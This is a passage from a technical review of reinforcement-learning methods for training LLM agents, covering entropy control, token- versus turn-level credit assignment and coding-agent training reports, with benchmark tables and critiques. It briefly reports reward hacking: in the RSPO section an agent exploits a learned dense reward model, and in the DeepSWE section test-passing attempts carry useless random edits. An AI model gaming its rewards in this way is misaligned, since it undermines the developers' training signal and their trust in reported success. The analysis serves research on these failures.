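|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5B, DAPO | 70.5 | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 64.6 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 72.9 |
| 7B, DAPO | 78.7 | 83.2 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| 7B, PPO | 80.4 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 67.4 |

Dropping the reasoning helped GRPO and DAPO in every case but hurt PPO in three of four. It also hurt models trained only on examples, so the reasoning was useful and the problem arose in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar in *RAGEN*. On Sokoban, the agent's reasoning shrank from 307 to 90 tokens during training, and removing it made little difference to the success rate.

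Zhang and Zhang measured entropy on the action tokens alone, which are a small part of each response. This entropy was generally lower when the agent reasoned before acting than when it did not. They conclude that reasoning commits the agent to an action and narrows exploration.

The measurement doesn't quite show this. Suppose a coding agent's reasoning picks each of three files a third of the time, and the agent always opens the file it picked. Its action entropy after reasoning is zero, yet it explores all three files. Knowing the reasoning can never raise the average uncertainty about the action, so some drop would appear even if reasoning left the overall mix of actions unchanged. Counting the different actions across repeated attempts would be a better test. The success rates are stronger evidence, though they don't show why dropping the reasoning helps.

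The proposed remedy, Act-before-Reasoning (ActRe), first trains the agent to write its action before its reasoning, with a higher sampling temperature at tokens where actions branch. In the second stage, the agent returns to the normal order. On ALFWorld, ActRe raised GRPO's success rate from 73 to 83 per cent with the smaller model and from 78 to 86 per cent with the larger one. GRPO without any reasoning scores about the same as ActRe, so on this benchmark the second stage mainly restores the agent's reasoning without lowering its success rate.

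On ALFWorld, an ordinary entropy bonus improved on GRPO by 5 points with one model and 4 with the other. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, adding one hardly changed accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature throughout the response gained only 2 points with each model on ALFWorld, perhaps because most of the extra variety was in the wording of the reasoning.

### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

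If an agent never tries the right actions, entropy control can only make it try random actions more often. A reward for partial progress can guide exploration, but the agent may learn to collect that reward without finishing the task. Reward-swap policy optimisation (Liu, Guo and colleagues, *RSPO*, 2026) uses such a reward only to gather data.

A copy of the agent trains for three steps on dense rewards, which a separate 3-billion-parameter model assigns to each turn. That model learned to split an attempt's final reward into contributions that add up to it. The copy then attempts tasks, and the trainer stores these attempts with their real outcomes in place of the dense rewards. The original agent trains for three steps on outcomes alone, with one eighth of its data coming from the stored attempts. The cycle then repeats from the updated agent.

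The stored attempts come from a different policy, so a token's probability ratio can fall outside PPO's clip range before any update. If a token had probability 0.05 under that policy and has 0.10 under the agent, its ratio starts at 2, and with a positive advantage the ordinary clip would remove its gradient immediately. Liu and colleagues centre the clip range on the starting ratio instead. With ε = 0.2, the range becomes 1.8 to 2.2, so the agent's probability can move between 0.09 and 0.11 before the clip acts.

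They tested RSPO on top of PPO, GRPO and GiGPO (a GRPO variant that adds turn-level advantages). The table gives average success rates in per cent over three seeds, with and without RSPO.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.0 → 76.6 | 57.3 → 69.3 | 80.7 → 83.1 | 70.6 → 74.0 |
| GRPO | 69.0 → 74.7 | 65.1 → 70.6 | 78.4 → 80.2 | 68.5 → 75.0 |
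| GiGPO | 88.8 → 90.4 | 67.4 → 75.3 | 92.4 → 95.3 | 75.3 → 77.3 |

All twelve averages improved, which is more convincing than any single gain because the standard deviation between seeds was often several points. The runs had equal numbers of final updates, but RSPO used extra compute to train the copy and collect its attempts.

Controls on WebShop with the smaller model and GRPO suggest that the gain did not come from the extra computation. When the copy trained on outcomes instead of dense rewards, success was 64.1 per cent, about the same as plain GRPO's 65.1. When the store held the agent's own old attempts, success was 57.0 per cent. The choice of stored attempts mattered even more. Picking those with the highest rewards gave 70.6 per cent, and picking at random gave 12.8. Early in training, most randomly picked attempts are failures, and PPO's clip does not cap the weight of their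 tokens.

Training on the dense rewards alone first raised the success rate and then lowered it, while the dense reward kept climbing. The agent had learned to exploit the reward model. The researchers also counted how often agents revisited the same states within a fixed window. Between steps 50 and 145, the count rose from 1,011 to 1,167 with GRPO and fell from 917 to 623 with RSPO. The count is more direct evidence about exploration than token entropy is, because rewording the reasoning doesn't change it.

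### Collapse or instability

Xu and colleagues regard swings in entropy as the main danger for agents, while Petrenko and colleagues worry more about collapse. Differences in their training set-ups may explain much of the disagreement. The worst swings came from PPO on ScienceWorld, where plain GRPO was already fairly successful. The critic may have contributed to them, because its errors change as it learns, and this changes the advantages. The clearest collapse came from GRPO with equal clip bounds and reused data. In the same environment, entropy instead grew out of control with a wider upper bound and higher numerical precision. Neither failure seems inherent to multi-turn training.

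The two groups also disagree about how entropy should change during training. REPO-R and ADAPO are designed to hold it at its initial level. In EPO's successful ScienceWorld run it fell smoothly from 1.2 to 0.3 nats, and Wang and colleagues also associate a steady decline with effective learning. Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments favour a gradual decline over a constant target. Low entropy alone is therefore a poor reason to stop a run. A sudden change is more worrying, especially if the agent also starts repeating the same actions.

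The longer an agent's actions are, the less entropy it can tolerate. An ALFWorld command has only a few tokens. If the agent gets 0.1 per cent of tokens wrong, 99.5 per cent of five-token commands contain no errors, but only 61 per cent of the 500-token edits in the bug-fix example do. An entropy bonus that helps on ALFWorld could therefore seriously hurt performance in a code repository. AppWorld agents write code, so the AppWorld results are the best guide here, and they support using fresh data and careful numerics at least as much as explicit entropy control.

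## Controlled experiments on agents: credit by token or by turn

The length of an agent's actions also affects how PPO assigns credit. In the bug fix, the model generates 20,000 tokens but receives only 40 responses from the environment. A trainer can treat each token or each turn as an action, or combine the two.

The choice between token and turn comes up in three parts of PPO, and a trainer can set each separately. The critic can predict the chance of success before every token or once per turn. GAE can shrink credit at every token or at every turn. The clip can compare the old and new probabilities of a single token or of everything the agent wrote in a turn. GRPO gives every decision in an attempt the same advantage, as *T2SPO* (2026) notes, so the only choice is whether to clip by token or by turn.

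ArCHer (2024) was an early method with two levels. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a turn-level actor-critic algorithm combined with a token-level policy-gradient update. ArCHer's critic learns the value of whole responses, and its policy uses those values to learn which tokens to write. Turn-PPO works with whole turns throughout.

### Turn-PPO

In Turn-PPO, the state is the whole context at the start of a turn, and the action is the agent's complete response. The critic makes one prediction per turn, at the last token of the environment's latest message. If V(n) is its prediction before turn n, the prediction error is γ · V(n+1) − V(n), or R − V(n) for the last turn. GAE combines these errors across turns, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. The probability ratio is the product of the response's token ratios, so PPO clips the response as a whole.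 Turn-PPO needs no more computation than ordinary PPO.

Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that token-level critics have difficulty because they must handle two kinds of step. Most steps add one token to the context, but the step between turns adds an entire tool reply. The researchers expect this mixture to push the critic's predictions towards an average. Their explanation is plausible, but their experiments compare rewards and don't measure the critics' accuracy.

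Longer steps make it easier to use a λ below 1. With the paper's preferred settings for Turn-PPO, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an error's weight is multiplied by 0.891 for each turn it is carried back. In a 40-turn bug fix, the final error reaches the first turn with a weight of 0.891³⁹, or about 1 per cent, whereas with λ = 0.95 per token it would be practically zero. The experiments used much shorter tasks. WebShop agents are instructed to make a purchase within ten actions, and over ten turns the final error still reaches the first turn with a weight of 35 per cent.

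The researchers trained three Qwen models on WebShop and Sokoban, using RAGEN's code and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. The table gives average rewards.

| Environment and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
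| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO scored highest in all five settings. It beat token-level PPO by a substantial margin on Sokoban but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs. Switching off Qwen3's reasoning raised Turn-PPO's reward from 0.55 to 0.80, far more than any change of algorithm did.

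The two versions of PPO also differed in γ and λ. Token-level PPO used 1 for both, because lower values kept the reward from reaching early tokens. Some of Turn-PPO's lead may therefore come from using a λ below 1, which reduces noise. This could count as a benefit of turn-level credit, which makes the lower λ usable, but the experiment can't separate it from the effects of the new critic and the new clip.

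The paper is also inconsistent about how many attempts PPO made at each task. The main text gives one attempt as both the baseline and the best setting, on the grounds that a wider variety of tasks helps the critic generalise. The appendix lists 16 for PPO on Sokoban, the same as for GRPO. If the appendix is right, task variety can't explain why GRPO collapsed on Sokoban and PPO didn't.

Both versions were sensitive to learning rates. The critic's rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the policy's, or training could stall or diverge. Training T1 was troublesome even with a factor of ten, so the right ratio probably depends on the model and task.

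To find out why GRPO crashed, the researchers changed it in three ways on WebShop. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, removed the KL penalty, and made fewer attempts at more tasks. Only the last change helped, and it only delayed the crash. They doubt that entropy collapse was the main cause, because rewards still varied between attempts. But rewards can vary widely even when average token entropy is close to zero.

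### What a whole-turn clip discards

On Sokoban, Turn-PPO clipped a much larger share of tokens than token-level PPO did. Li, Zhou and colleagues see this as a safeguard against large policy changes. Token-level clipping can miss a large change to a whole turn, as in the earlier example of 500 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01.

Clipping a whole turn also removes the gradient from useful tokens. Suppose a successful bug fix contains a 500-token edit, and an update raises the probability of one token from 0.50 to 0.65 while the others stay the same. The ratio for the whole turn is then 1.3, so a whole-turn clip removes the gradient from all 500 tokens, while a token-level clip would remove it only from the token that changed.

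The probability ratio for a long turn can also leave the clip range by chance. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single token's ratio would almost never reach the usual bounds of 0.8 and 1.2. Over a 500-token turn, the standard deviation of the summed logarithms is 0.02 × √500, or about 0.45, so the turn's ratio would be above 1.2 about 34 per cent of the time and below 0.8 about 31 per cent of the time. Clipping removes the gradient above the range only when the advantage is positive, and below it only when the advantage is negative, so roughly a third of these turns would lose their gradients, compared with hardly any five-token commands. Small numerical mismatches between the sampling and training engines add up in the same way, so an agent that writes long edits could lose much of its data before the policy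 has changed.

The whole-turn ratio can also be less safe when the advantage is negative, because PPO doesn't cap the ratio in that case. If the turn with 500 ratios of 1.01 comes from a failed attempt, PPO multiplies the gradient of every token in it by their product, 145. A token-level ratio would multiply each by only 1.01.

One remedy, which Li, Zhou and colleagues mention as an option, is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios. But with the usual clip range, PPO would then almost never clip a long edit. For the mean to exceed 1.2, a 500-token turn would have to become 1.2⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁹, times as probable.

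### ST-PPO: stabilising reused data

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) use this geometric mean in *ST-PPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine in at most three turns. Ordinary PPO improved quickly and then collapsed. In one failed run, the critic's advantages began to fluctuate widely between steps 250 and 300, the share of valid tool calls fell, and the gradient exploded. In failed runs on medical questions, most of the clipped tokens were formatting marks such as angle brackets. Once the model stopped producing these correctly, its searches failed.

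Their critic still predicts a value before every token, with γ = λ = 1. However, because all tokens in a turn share one ratio, the gradient for the turn works out as

w · Ā · ∇ ln π(turn)

where w is the geometric mean of the token ratios and Ā is the average advantage in the turn, with clipped tokens counted as zero. Every token therefore receives the same credit, and the critic's distinctions within the turn disappear.

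Sharing the ratio reduced the size of the gradient by several orders of magnitude, but performance still dropped sharply at times. The researchers therefore added a correction based on the clip. PPO's gradient equals the gradient without clipping minus C, the part that clipping removes. If C is large, many influential tokens have moved outside the clip range, which suggests that the old data are no longer reliable. The method divides the gradient by the size of C whenever that size exceeds 1, so it takes smaller steps on such data.

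With both changes, performance averaged over three runs stayed steady on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two sets of search questions. The method also remained stable with four updates per batch, where ordinary PPO deteriorated. Limiting the size of the final gradient, a common safeguard, only delayed PPO's collapse.

The correction may matter more than the turn-level ratio, though. The paper's first version reports that the correction also prevented collapse when PPO kept its token-level ratios. A later version renames the method SO-PPO and applies the correction alone to GRPO, again with token-level ratios. Training was stable there too, but not with ordinary GRPO or with GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses.

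The critic-free version also did better on medical questions. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. Search-R1's PPO recipe reached 46.1 per cent at its best checkpoint, below the 48.0 per cent the untrained model scored by reasoning step by step. GSPO reached 51.6, SO-PPO 53.9 and the stabilised GRPO 55.3. With at most three turns, there was little need to distinguish one turn from another, which may be why the critic didn't help. The result may not hold for longer tasks, such as a 40-turn bug fix.

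### VETTA: one critic with two outputs

Two methods from October 2026 keep the turn as the main unit of credit but also distinguish the tokens within it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, give one critic two outputs. One predicts the value of each turn before the agent responds, and the other predicts a value before every token. The policy's advantage for token j in turn k is

A(k, j) = A_turn(k) + α · ( A_tok(k, j) − average of A_tok over turn k )

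Subtracting the average lets the token part shift credit within a turn without changing the turn's average. VETTA keeps PPO's token-level ratio and clip, so one token whose probability changes too much doesn't remove the rest of a long edit from the update.

The turn part uses γ = λ = 0.95, which gives the final error a weight of about 2 per cent at the first of 40 turns. The token part uses γ = λ = 1, so each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Subtracting the average over the turn's tokens cancels the reward and leaves the critic's average prediction over the turn minus its prediction at token j. The token part is therefore only as good as the critic's predictions within a turn. If these are flat, as critics' predictions tend to be, the token part is zero and only the turn's advantage is left.

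The critic also keeps only the first two of the 28 layers in the text models from which training starts. This reduced the median time spent on the critic per training step from 152 to 20 seconds on ALFWorld and from 92 to 8 seconds on WebShop. The two-layer critic also led to higher success rates than the full one on both benchmarks. This fits Shan and colleagues' finding that larger critics were no more accurate.

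The researchers compared VETTA with other methods, using 128 attempts per update for each. PPO\* is their token-level version, which carries credit from one turn to the next. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model played Sokoban, either with a reward only for finishing or with extra rewards for moving boxes onto or off targets. A 7-billion-parameter model did the ScienceWorld tasks. The table gives success rates as percentages.

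| Method | Sokoban, final reward only | Sokoban, extra rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO\* | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO beats PPO\* by a wide margin in all three columns, which is better evidence for turn-level credit than the Turn-PPO paper provides. VETTA's further gain is less certain. On ScienceWorld it is 1.5 points, roughly what chance could produce with 1,819 test tasks. VETTA also differs from Turn-PPO in its clip and critic size, so its token-level part may not be responsible for the gain.

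On ALFWorld, 7-billion-parameter models reached 95.5 per cent with VETTA and 94.3 with Turn-PPO. On WebShop, they reached 76.0 with VETTA and 74.8 with PPO\*. Where the paper gives error ranges, they come from repeated tests of one trained model, not from repeated training.

Six runs on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested the parts of the method. All used the two-layer critic and a token-level clip.

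| Advantage used to train the policy | Critic trained to predict | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token only | token values | 44.8 |
| Turn only | turn values | 68.0 |
| Token only | both | 67.4 |
| Turn only | both | 59.8 |
| Turn plus token, without subtracting the average | both | 55.0 |
| VETTA | both | 72.8 |

Subtracting the average made a difference of 17.8 points, which is the clearest evidence that this step helps. The other rows are harder to explain. Training the critic on both values improved results by 22.6 points with token-level credit but worsened them by 8.2 points with turn-level credit. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

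The results also depend heavily on α, which the researchers set separately for each benchmark. On WebShop, the smaller model's success rate was 73.8 per cent at α = 3 but 59.7 per cent at α = 1, below the 68.0 per cent from turn-level credit alone. On ALFWorld, success fell from 91.9 per cent at α = 1 to 79.8 per cent at α = 3. Anyone applying VETTA to a coding agent would have to search for a good value of α, and each trial would need a full training run.

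### Multiscale Policy Optimization

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* combines the two levels in a similar way but clips whole turns. It starts from the observation that, across 2,048 attempts by a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variation in the critic's predictions within an attempt. This suggests that most useful information arrives with the environment's replies, but it could also partly reflect value flattening, the tendency of critics to give neighbouring tokens similar values.

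The method needs only one critic output because the token-level prediction errors within a turn add up to the turn's prediction error. Every prediction cancels in the sum except those at the turn's two ends. GAE combines these sums with λ = 0.8 per turn. A separate calculation within each turn uses λ = 0.95 per token. The method subtracts the average from these token-level results and adds them to the turn's advantage.

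The turn-level estimate cancels the critic's predictions inside a turn, which protects the policy from errors in them. In one of the paper's examples, the first token of a four-token turn chooses between an action worth 0.55 and one worth 0.45. The critic correctly predicts 0.50 before the choice but wrongly predicts 0.35 after the better option. With λ = 0.8 per token, the better option gets an advantage of −0.15 + 0.8³ × 0.20, or about −0.05, so training makes it less likely. The turn-level estimate correctly gives 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05. Token-level GAE with λ = 1 gives the same answer, so the protection matters only to people who want a lower λ.

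The whole-turn ratio complicates token-level credit because, when every token in a turn has the same ratio, the token-level corrections sum to zero and disappear from the gradient, as they do in ST-PPO. The method avoids this by treating the other tokens' ratios as constants when it calculates each token's gradient. Each token then has the whole turn's ratio but keeps its own advantage. The clip still affects all of a turn's positive-advantage tokens together. If an edit's ratio is 1.3, they all lose their gradients, while tokens with negative advantages keep theirs.

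The table summarises the designs. The last column gives the weight of the final prediction error at the first turn of a 40-turn bug fix.

| Method | When the critic predicts | What the clip compares | Weight at first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level PPO, γ = λ = 1 | before every token | one token | 100% |
| Turn-PPO | once per turn | whole turn | 1.1% |
| ST-PPO | before every token | average over the turn | 100% |
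| VETTA | once per turn and before every token | one token | 1.8% |
| Multiscale Policy Optimization | before every token | whole turn | 0.02% |

At a weight of 0.02 per cent, the first turns of a long bug fix would depend almost entirely on the critic. The paper's search agents took at most 20 turns, and the weight at 20 turns is 1.4 per cent.

The paper also argues for turn-level ratios by extending the improvement bounds behind PPO's trust region. It shows that a token-level objective has an extra penalty, because changes to early tokens alter which later tokens the agent is likely to write. For 40 turns of 500 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the penalty is 78 for the turn-level objective and 1,076 for the token-level one. Both penalties far exceed the largest possible reward, so these bounds are vacuous, like the earlier ones.

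The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on tasks including search and office automation. VAPO and SAO are token-level methods with a critic, and SAO carries credit across turns. The table shows percentage success rates on two benchmarks for search agents, BrowseComp-Plus and GAIA, and on Automation Bench.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | GAIA, 4B | Automation, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | GAIA, 30B | Automation, 30B |
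|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 41.8 | 31.0 | 5.0 |
| GSPO | 38.6 | 34.3 | 5.2 | 40.2 | 35.3 | 6.2 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 31.7 | 11.7 | 45.2 | 35.7 | 14.2 |
| VAPO | 43.2 | 33.9 | 11.5 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 13.8 |
| SAO | 43.8 | 35.6 | 12.1 | 45.4 | 39.6 | 14.2 |
| Multiscale, token-level ratio | 45.7 | 36.4 | 12.5 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 13.2 |
| Multiscale, whole-turn ratio | 48.1 | 39.5 | 13.3 | 50.3 | 43.4 | 15.0 |

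Replacing the token-level ratio with the whole-turn ratio raised every score in this table, by 0.8 to 3.1 points. This is the most direct test of whether to clip by token or by turn, because the advantages stayed the same. The result goes against the worry about long edits, though search agents' actions are usually queries rather than 500 tokens of code.

Credit within turns mattered more than the ratio. When the researchers gave all tokens in a turn the same advantage, the smaller model scored 41.8 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, 1 point above ordinary PPO. Restoring the token-level part of the advantage added 6.3 points. Doubling the strength of that part lowered the score by 2.9 points, so this method also needs tuning, though it seems less sensitive than VETTA.

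Each setting had one training run, and the researchers reported its best checkpoint. The settings they chose also gave the best result on all six search scores in their sweep, so the method's lead may partly reflect selection. Raising λ from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.7 points, while the larger change to 0.60 reduced it by only 0.6. This suggests that differences of 1 or 2 points may be noise.

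The gains persisted when the agents had many attempts. With 32 attempts per task, the smaller model solved 69.9 per cent of GAIA tasks, 5.8 percentage points more than it did with the better of GRPO and PPO. Its token entropy was comparatively low, which is further evidence that low entropy doesn't necessarily mean a narrow range of strategies.

### The case for training without a critic

VETTA's two-layer critic took about 4 per cent of the time per training step, compared with 26 to 28 per cent for the full-size critic. This is strong evidence against the usual argument for GRPO, given in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), that a critic must be about as large as the policy.

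A better argument is that critics are often inaccurate, and the mixed results for token-level PPO support it. In VETTA's tests, token-level PPO beat GRPO by 7 points on Sokoban with only a final reward but lost by 32 points with extra rewards. With the 4-billion-parameter model in the Multiscale experiments, it was ahead on BrowseComp-Plus and behind on GAIA. In Xu and colleagues' EPO experiments, PPO was far behind GRPO on ScienceWorld but ahead on ALFWorld. Token-level PPO's clearest success is on Automation Bench, where it solved almost three times as many tasks as GRPO at both model sizes.

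Critics that estimate value per turn have done better. Turn-PPO beat GRPO in every setting in its own paper and in all three columns of VETTA's table, often by a wide margin. The methods' designers ran most of the comparisons, but VETTA's developers had no obvious reason to favour Turn-PPO, a competing baseline. For long tasks with one final reward, a turn-level critic therefore looks worth trying before giving up on critics.

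GiGPO, another method without a critic, does better than GRPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that GiGPO compares actions taken from the same environment state in different attempts, and adds the result to GRPO's comparison of whole attempts. With 7-billion-parameter models, it reached 90.2 per cent on ALFWorld and 75.2 on WebShop, close to VETTA's 95.5 and 76.0. These environments have a limited number of rooms and web pages, so attempts often reach the same state. In a code repository, attempts with different edits seldom do, so GiGPO would have few turns to compare after the first ones.

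## Training reports from coding agents

Full-scale training runs for coding agents take too much compute to repeat with one setting changed at a time. Training DeepSWE, an open coding agent from July 2025, took six days on 64 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. Its developers made seven changes to GRPO, so removing each in turn would have taken about 64,500 more GPU-hours, even with only one run per change.

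A training report seldom shows which part of a recipe made it work, but it can show that an agent didn't need a particular technique, as when the agent improves a great deal without an entropy bonus.

### Code edits as actions

Even producing a code edit in a valid format is difficult. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the full text of the files it had to change and asked for search-and-replace edits. Only 12.2 per cent of its answers had the correct format. Supervised training on examples raised this to 96.2 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.6 per cent, so an agent can learn the format from examples before it has to learn from test results.

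A well-formed edit can still fail because of one token. A missing bracket or wrongly indented line can stop a Python file from loading, and every test that imports the file then fails. An edit one character away from a correct fix can therefore earn the same reward as no edit.

Most bugs also have many correct fixes. An agent can check for a missing value where a function receives it or where another function produces it, and the two patches may share no lines. Success is therefore less rare than in the earlier worst-case calculation, which allowed only one right token at each position. But once the agent has started writing one fix, most of the remaining tokens have few good alternatives.

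The agent can run tests while it works, but usually only the final run counts towards the reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward can't rank two attempts with the same outcome. An agent that found the faulty function but made a small mistake in the repair gets 0, and so does one that edited only the documentation.

### DeepSWE

*DeepSWE*, published by Together AI and the Agentica team on 2 July 2025, describes training Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone. The developers used 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of real software repositories with tests, and excluded repositories that also appear in their evaluation benchmark. In each training step, the agent made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

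After 200 training steps, the agent solved 42 per cent of the 500 human-checked GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 23 per cent before training. This gain is far too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that a PPO variant without a critic can train a coding agent from a single reward at the end of each attempt.

The starting model was already fairly capable, though. If it had a 23 per cent chance of solving each training task, 88 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably lower, but many groups must have provided a training signal from the start.

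The developers made these choices:

- They adopted clip-higher from DAPO to encourage exploration and keep entropy stable. The announcement doesn't give the bounds.
- They removed the KL penalty, so that the agent could move away from the starting model.
- They calculated advantages as LOOP does, and divided the loss by a constant instead of by each attempt's length.
- They left out the entropy bonus. With it, entropy eventually grew exponentially and training collapsed.
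- They masked attempts that ran out of context, steps or time.

The entropy explosion fits the theory that a bonus rewards random slips across a huge vocabulary. But Together AI doesn't report the coefficient's size, so a smaller or adaptive bonus might have worked. The evidence for the other choices is also indirect. The comparison of the modified algorithm with plain GRPO used a small game, Frozen Lake, and tested several changes at once. The test of masking used Qwen3-14B.

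Together AI suggests that an entropy bonus is unnecessary if the starting model's token entropy is between 0.3 and 1 nats. A run in *What Broke & Why* shows that starting in this range doesn't guarantee stability. Its 14-billion-parameter model began at 0.42 nats and trained with plain GRPO on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy fell to 0.03 nats in thirty steps, and the outputs shrank to about four tokens. The run used a smaller model and far fewer tasks than DeepSWE and lacked DeepSWE's changes to GRPO, so it doesn't show that an entropy bonus would have prevented the collapse.

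Clip-higher is a common response to this kind of collapse. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent also trained with GRPO and a wider upper clipping bound, for the same reason as DAPO.

### Tasks that every attempt fails

DeepSWE's developers also tried two other sets of tasks, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, but the agent improved little. It often failed every attempt at a task, which left it nothing to learn from. The developers conclude that R2E-Gym worked best because it offered enough tasks of gradually increasing difficulty.

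The DeepSWE team also tried reinforcement learning on four models that had first been trained on attempts by Claude models, but none improved after 100 iterations. This is surprising, because other developers have had success with supervised training first, including on SWE-smith. The quality of the examples may explain the difference, since DeepSWE's supervised models scored slightly below a comparable existing agent.

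Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, found another way to use tasks that an agent never solves. According to its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), many failures were near misses, in which the agent found the right code but overlooked something such as a decisive test assertion. Giving the agent hints about what to inspect, but not the solution, raised the pass rate on these tasks from zero to roughly 20 per cent. At that rate, 83 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. Kuaishou then generated new versions of the successful attempts without the hints and trained on those, so that the agent wouldn't learn to depend on hints it won't have later.

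### Accidental success

An attempt can pass the tests even if much of what the agent did was useless or harmful. Together AI gives the example of an agent that writes a correct patch in its first ten steps and then edits random files. Suppose it continues for another 40 steps until it hits the limit, and the tests still pass. If one other attempt in the group of eight also passes, every token in the agent's attempt gets an advantage of 0.86, including those in the 40 useless steps. Training then makes random edits more likely, and they may break the fix in a later attempt.

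Masking excludes attempts that hit a limit, including this example, from training. The agent then gets credit only if it decides to submit its work, which should encourage it to test the patch first. With masking, the 14-billion-parameter model's reward collapsed later or not at all.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Attempts that run out of steps probably fail more often than they pass, so masking also removes many negative updates. In experiments with mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues found that a small number of tokens in failed attempts could cause collapse. Masking could therefore help mainly by removing long failures. Counting how many masked attempts had passed the tests would help distinguish between the two explanations.

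Masking also has a drawback, since the agent gets no direct penalty for failing to finish. During DeepSWE's training, attempts took more steps while each response got shorter. The developers interpret this as reasoning spread over more steps, but it could also reflect the lack of a penalty for running long. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the code editor Cursor, reports no benefit from masking overlong attempts at small scale. Composer 2's developers kept these attempts in training and penalised length directly.

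Masking also can't catch an agent that makes random edits and then submits. Training with a critic and a low enough λ could in principle discourage a random edit even if the attempt passed, because the critic's predicted chance of success would fall after the edit.

### Rewarding similarity to the real patch

SWE-RL avoids the sparse reward by scoring each answer on how closely its text matches the developers' patch, instead of running tests. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues collected the patches from bug fixes that developers had merged into public repositories. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, except that an answer in the wrong format scored −1.

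Rewards then differ within almost every group, even if none of the answers is correct. Training also needs no working copy of the software, so far more data is usable. The researchers started with about 11 million filtered pull requests and trained on a selection of them.

To test the similarity score, they replaced it with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other well-formed answer. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because the model hardly ever reproduced the developers' patch exactly. The model learned the format about as well with either reward, presumably because badly formatted answers still received −1. But it repaired more bugs after training with the similarity score, which is direct evidence that partial credit helps when full success is rare.

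The similarity reward has a disadvantage: it compares the text of patches instead of their behaviour. If seven wrong patches closely resemble the real one and score 0.8, while a correct patch that takes a different approach scores 0.3, GRPO gives the correct patch an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong one +0.38. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage the model from exploring equivalent fixes. An entropy bonus or a wider clip wouldn't solve this problem, because the reward would still penalise the alternatives.

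When given the right files and allowed one answer per bug, the trained model fixed 34.8 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6 per cent for a model trained on examples. Its better-known score of 41.0 per cent came from generating 500 patches per bug and using generated tests to choose one. With 20 patches per bug, it scored 33.6 per cent. DeepSWE's 42 per cent is the average for a single attempt, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

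SWE-RL also provides little evidence about multi-turn training or PPO's clip. The model wrote one answer per problem, without tools, and the trainer took one optimisation step per batch, so the clip had no effect.

### SWE-Fuse and entropy-dependent clipping

In *SWE-Fuse*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust the clip range according to the entropy of each attempt. They first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on about 14,000 successful attempts by Google's Gemini 3. These attempts averaged 28 turns and about 19,700 tokens, close to the length of the bug fix in the running example. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 and leave-one-out advantages.

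Let H be the average token entropy of an attempt. The method rescales it within the minibatch:

h = (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

The clip range then extends from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where

ε = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · h, if the advantage is positive

ε = ε_max − (ε_max − ε_min) · h, otherwise

The paper doesn't give values for ε_min and ε_max. If they were 0.1 and 0.3, a successful attempt with the highest entropy in the minibatch would get ε = 0.3, and a failed one with the same entropy would get 0.1. Wen and colleagues want an uncertain agent to learn quickly from success without letting a noisy failure suppress actions that might be useful later.

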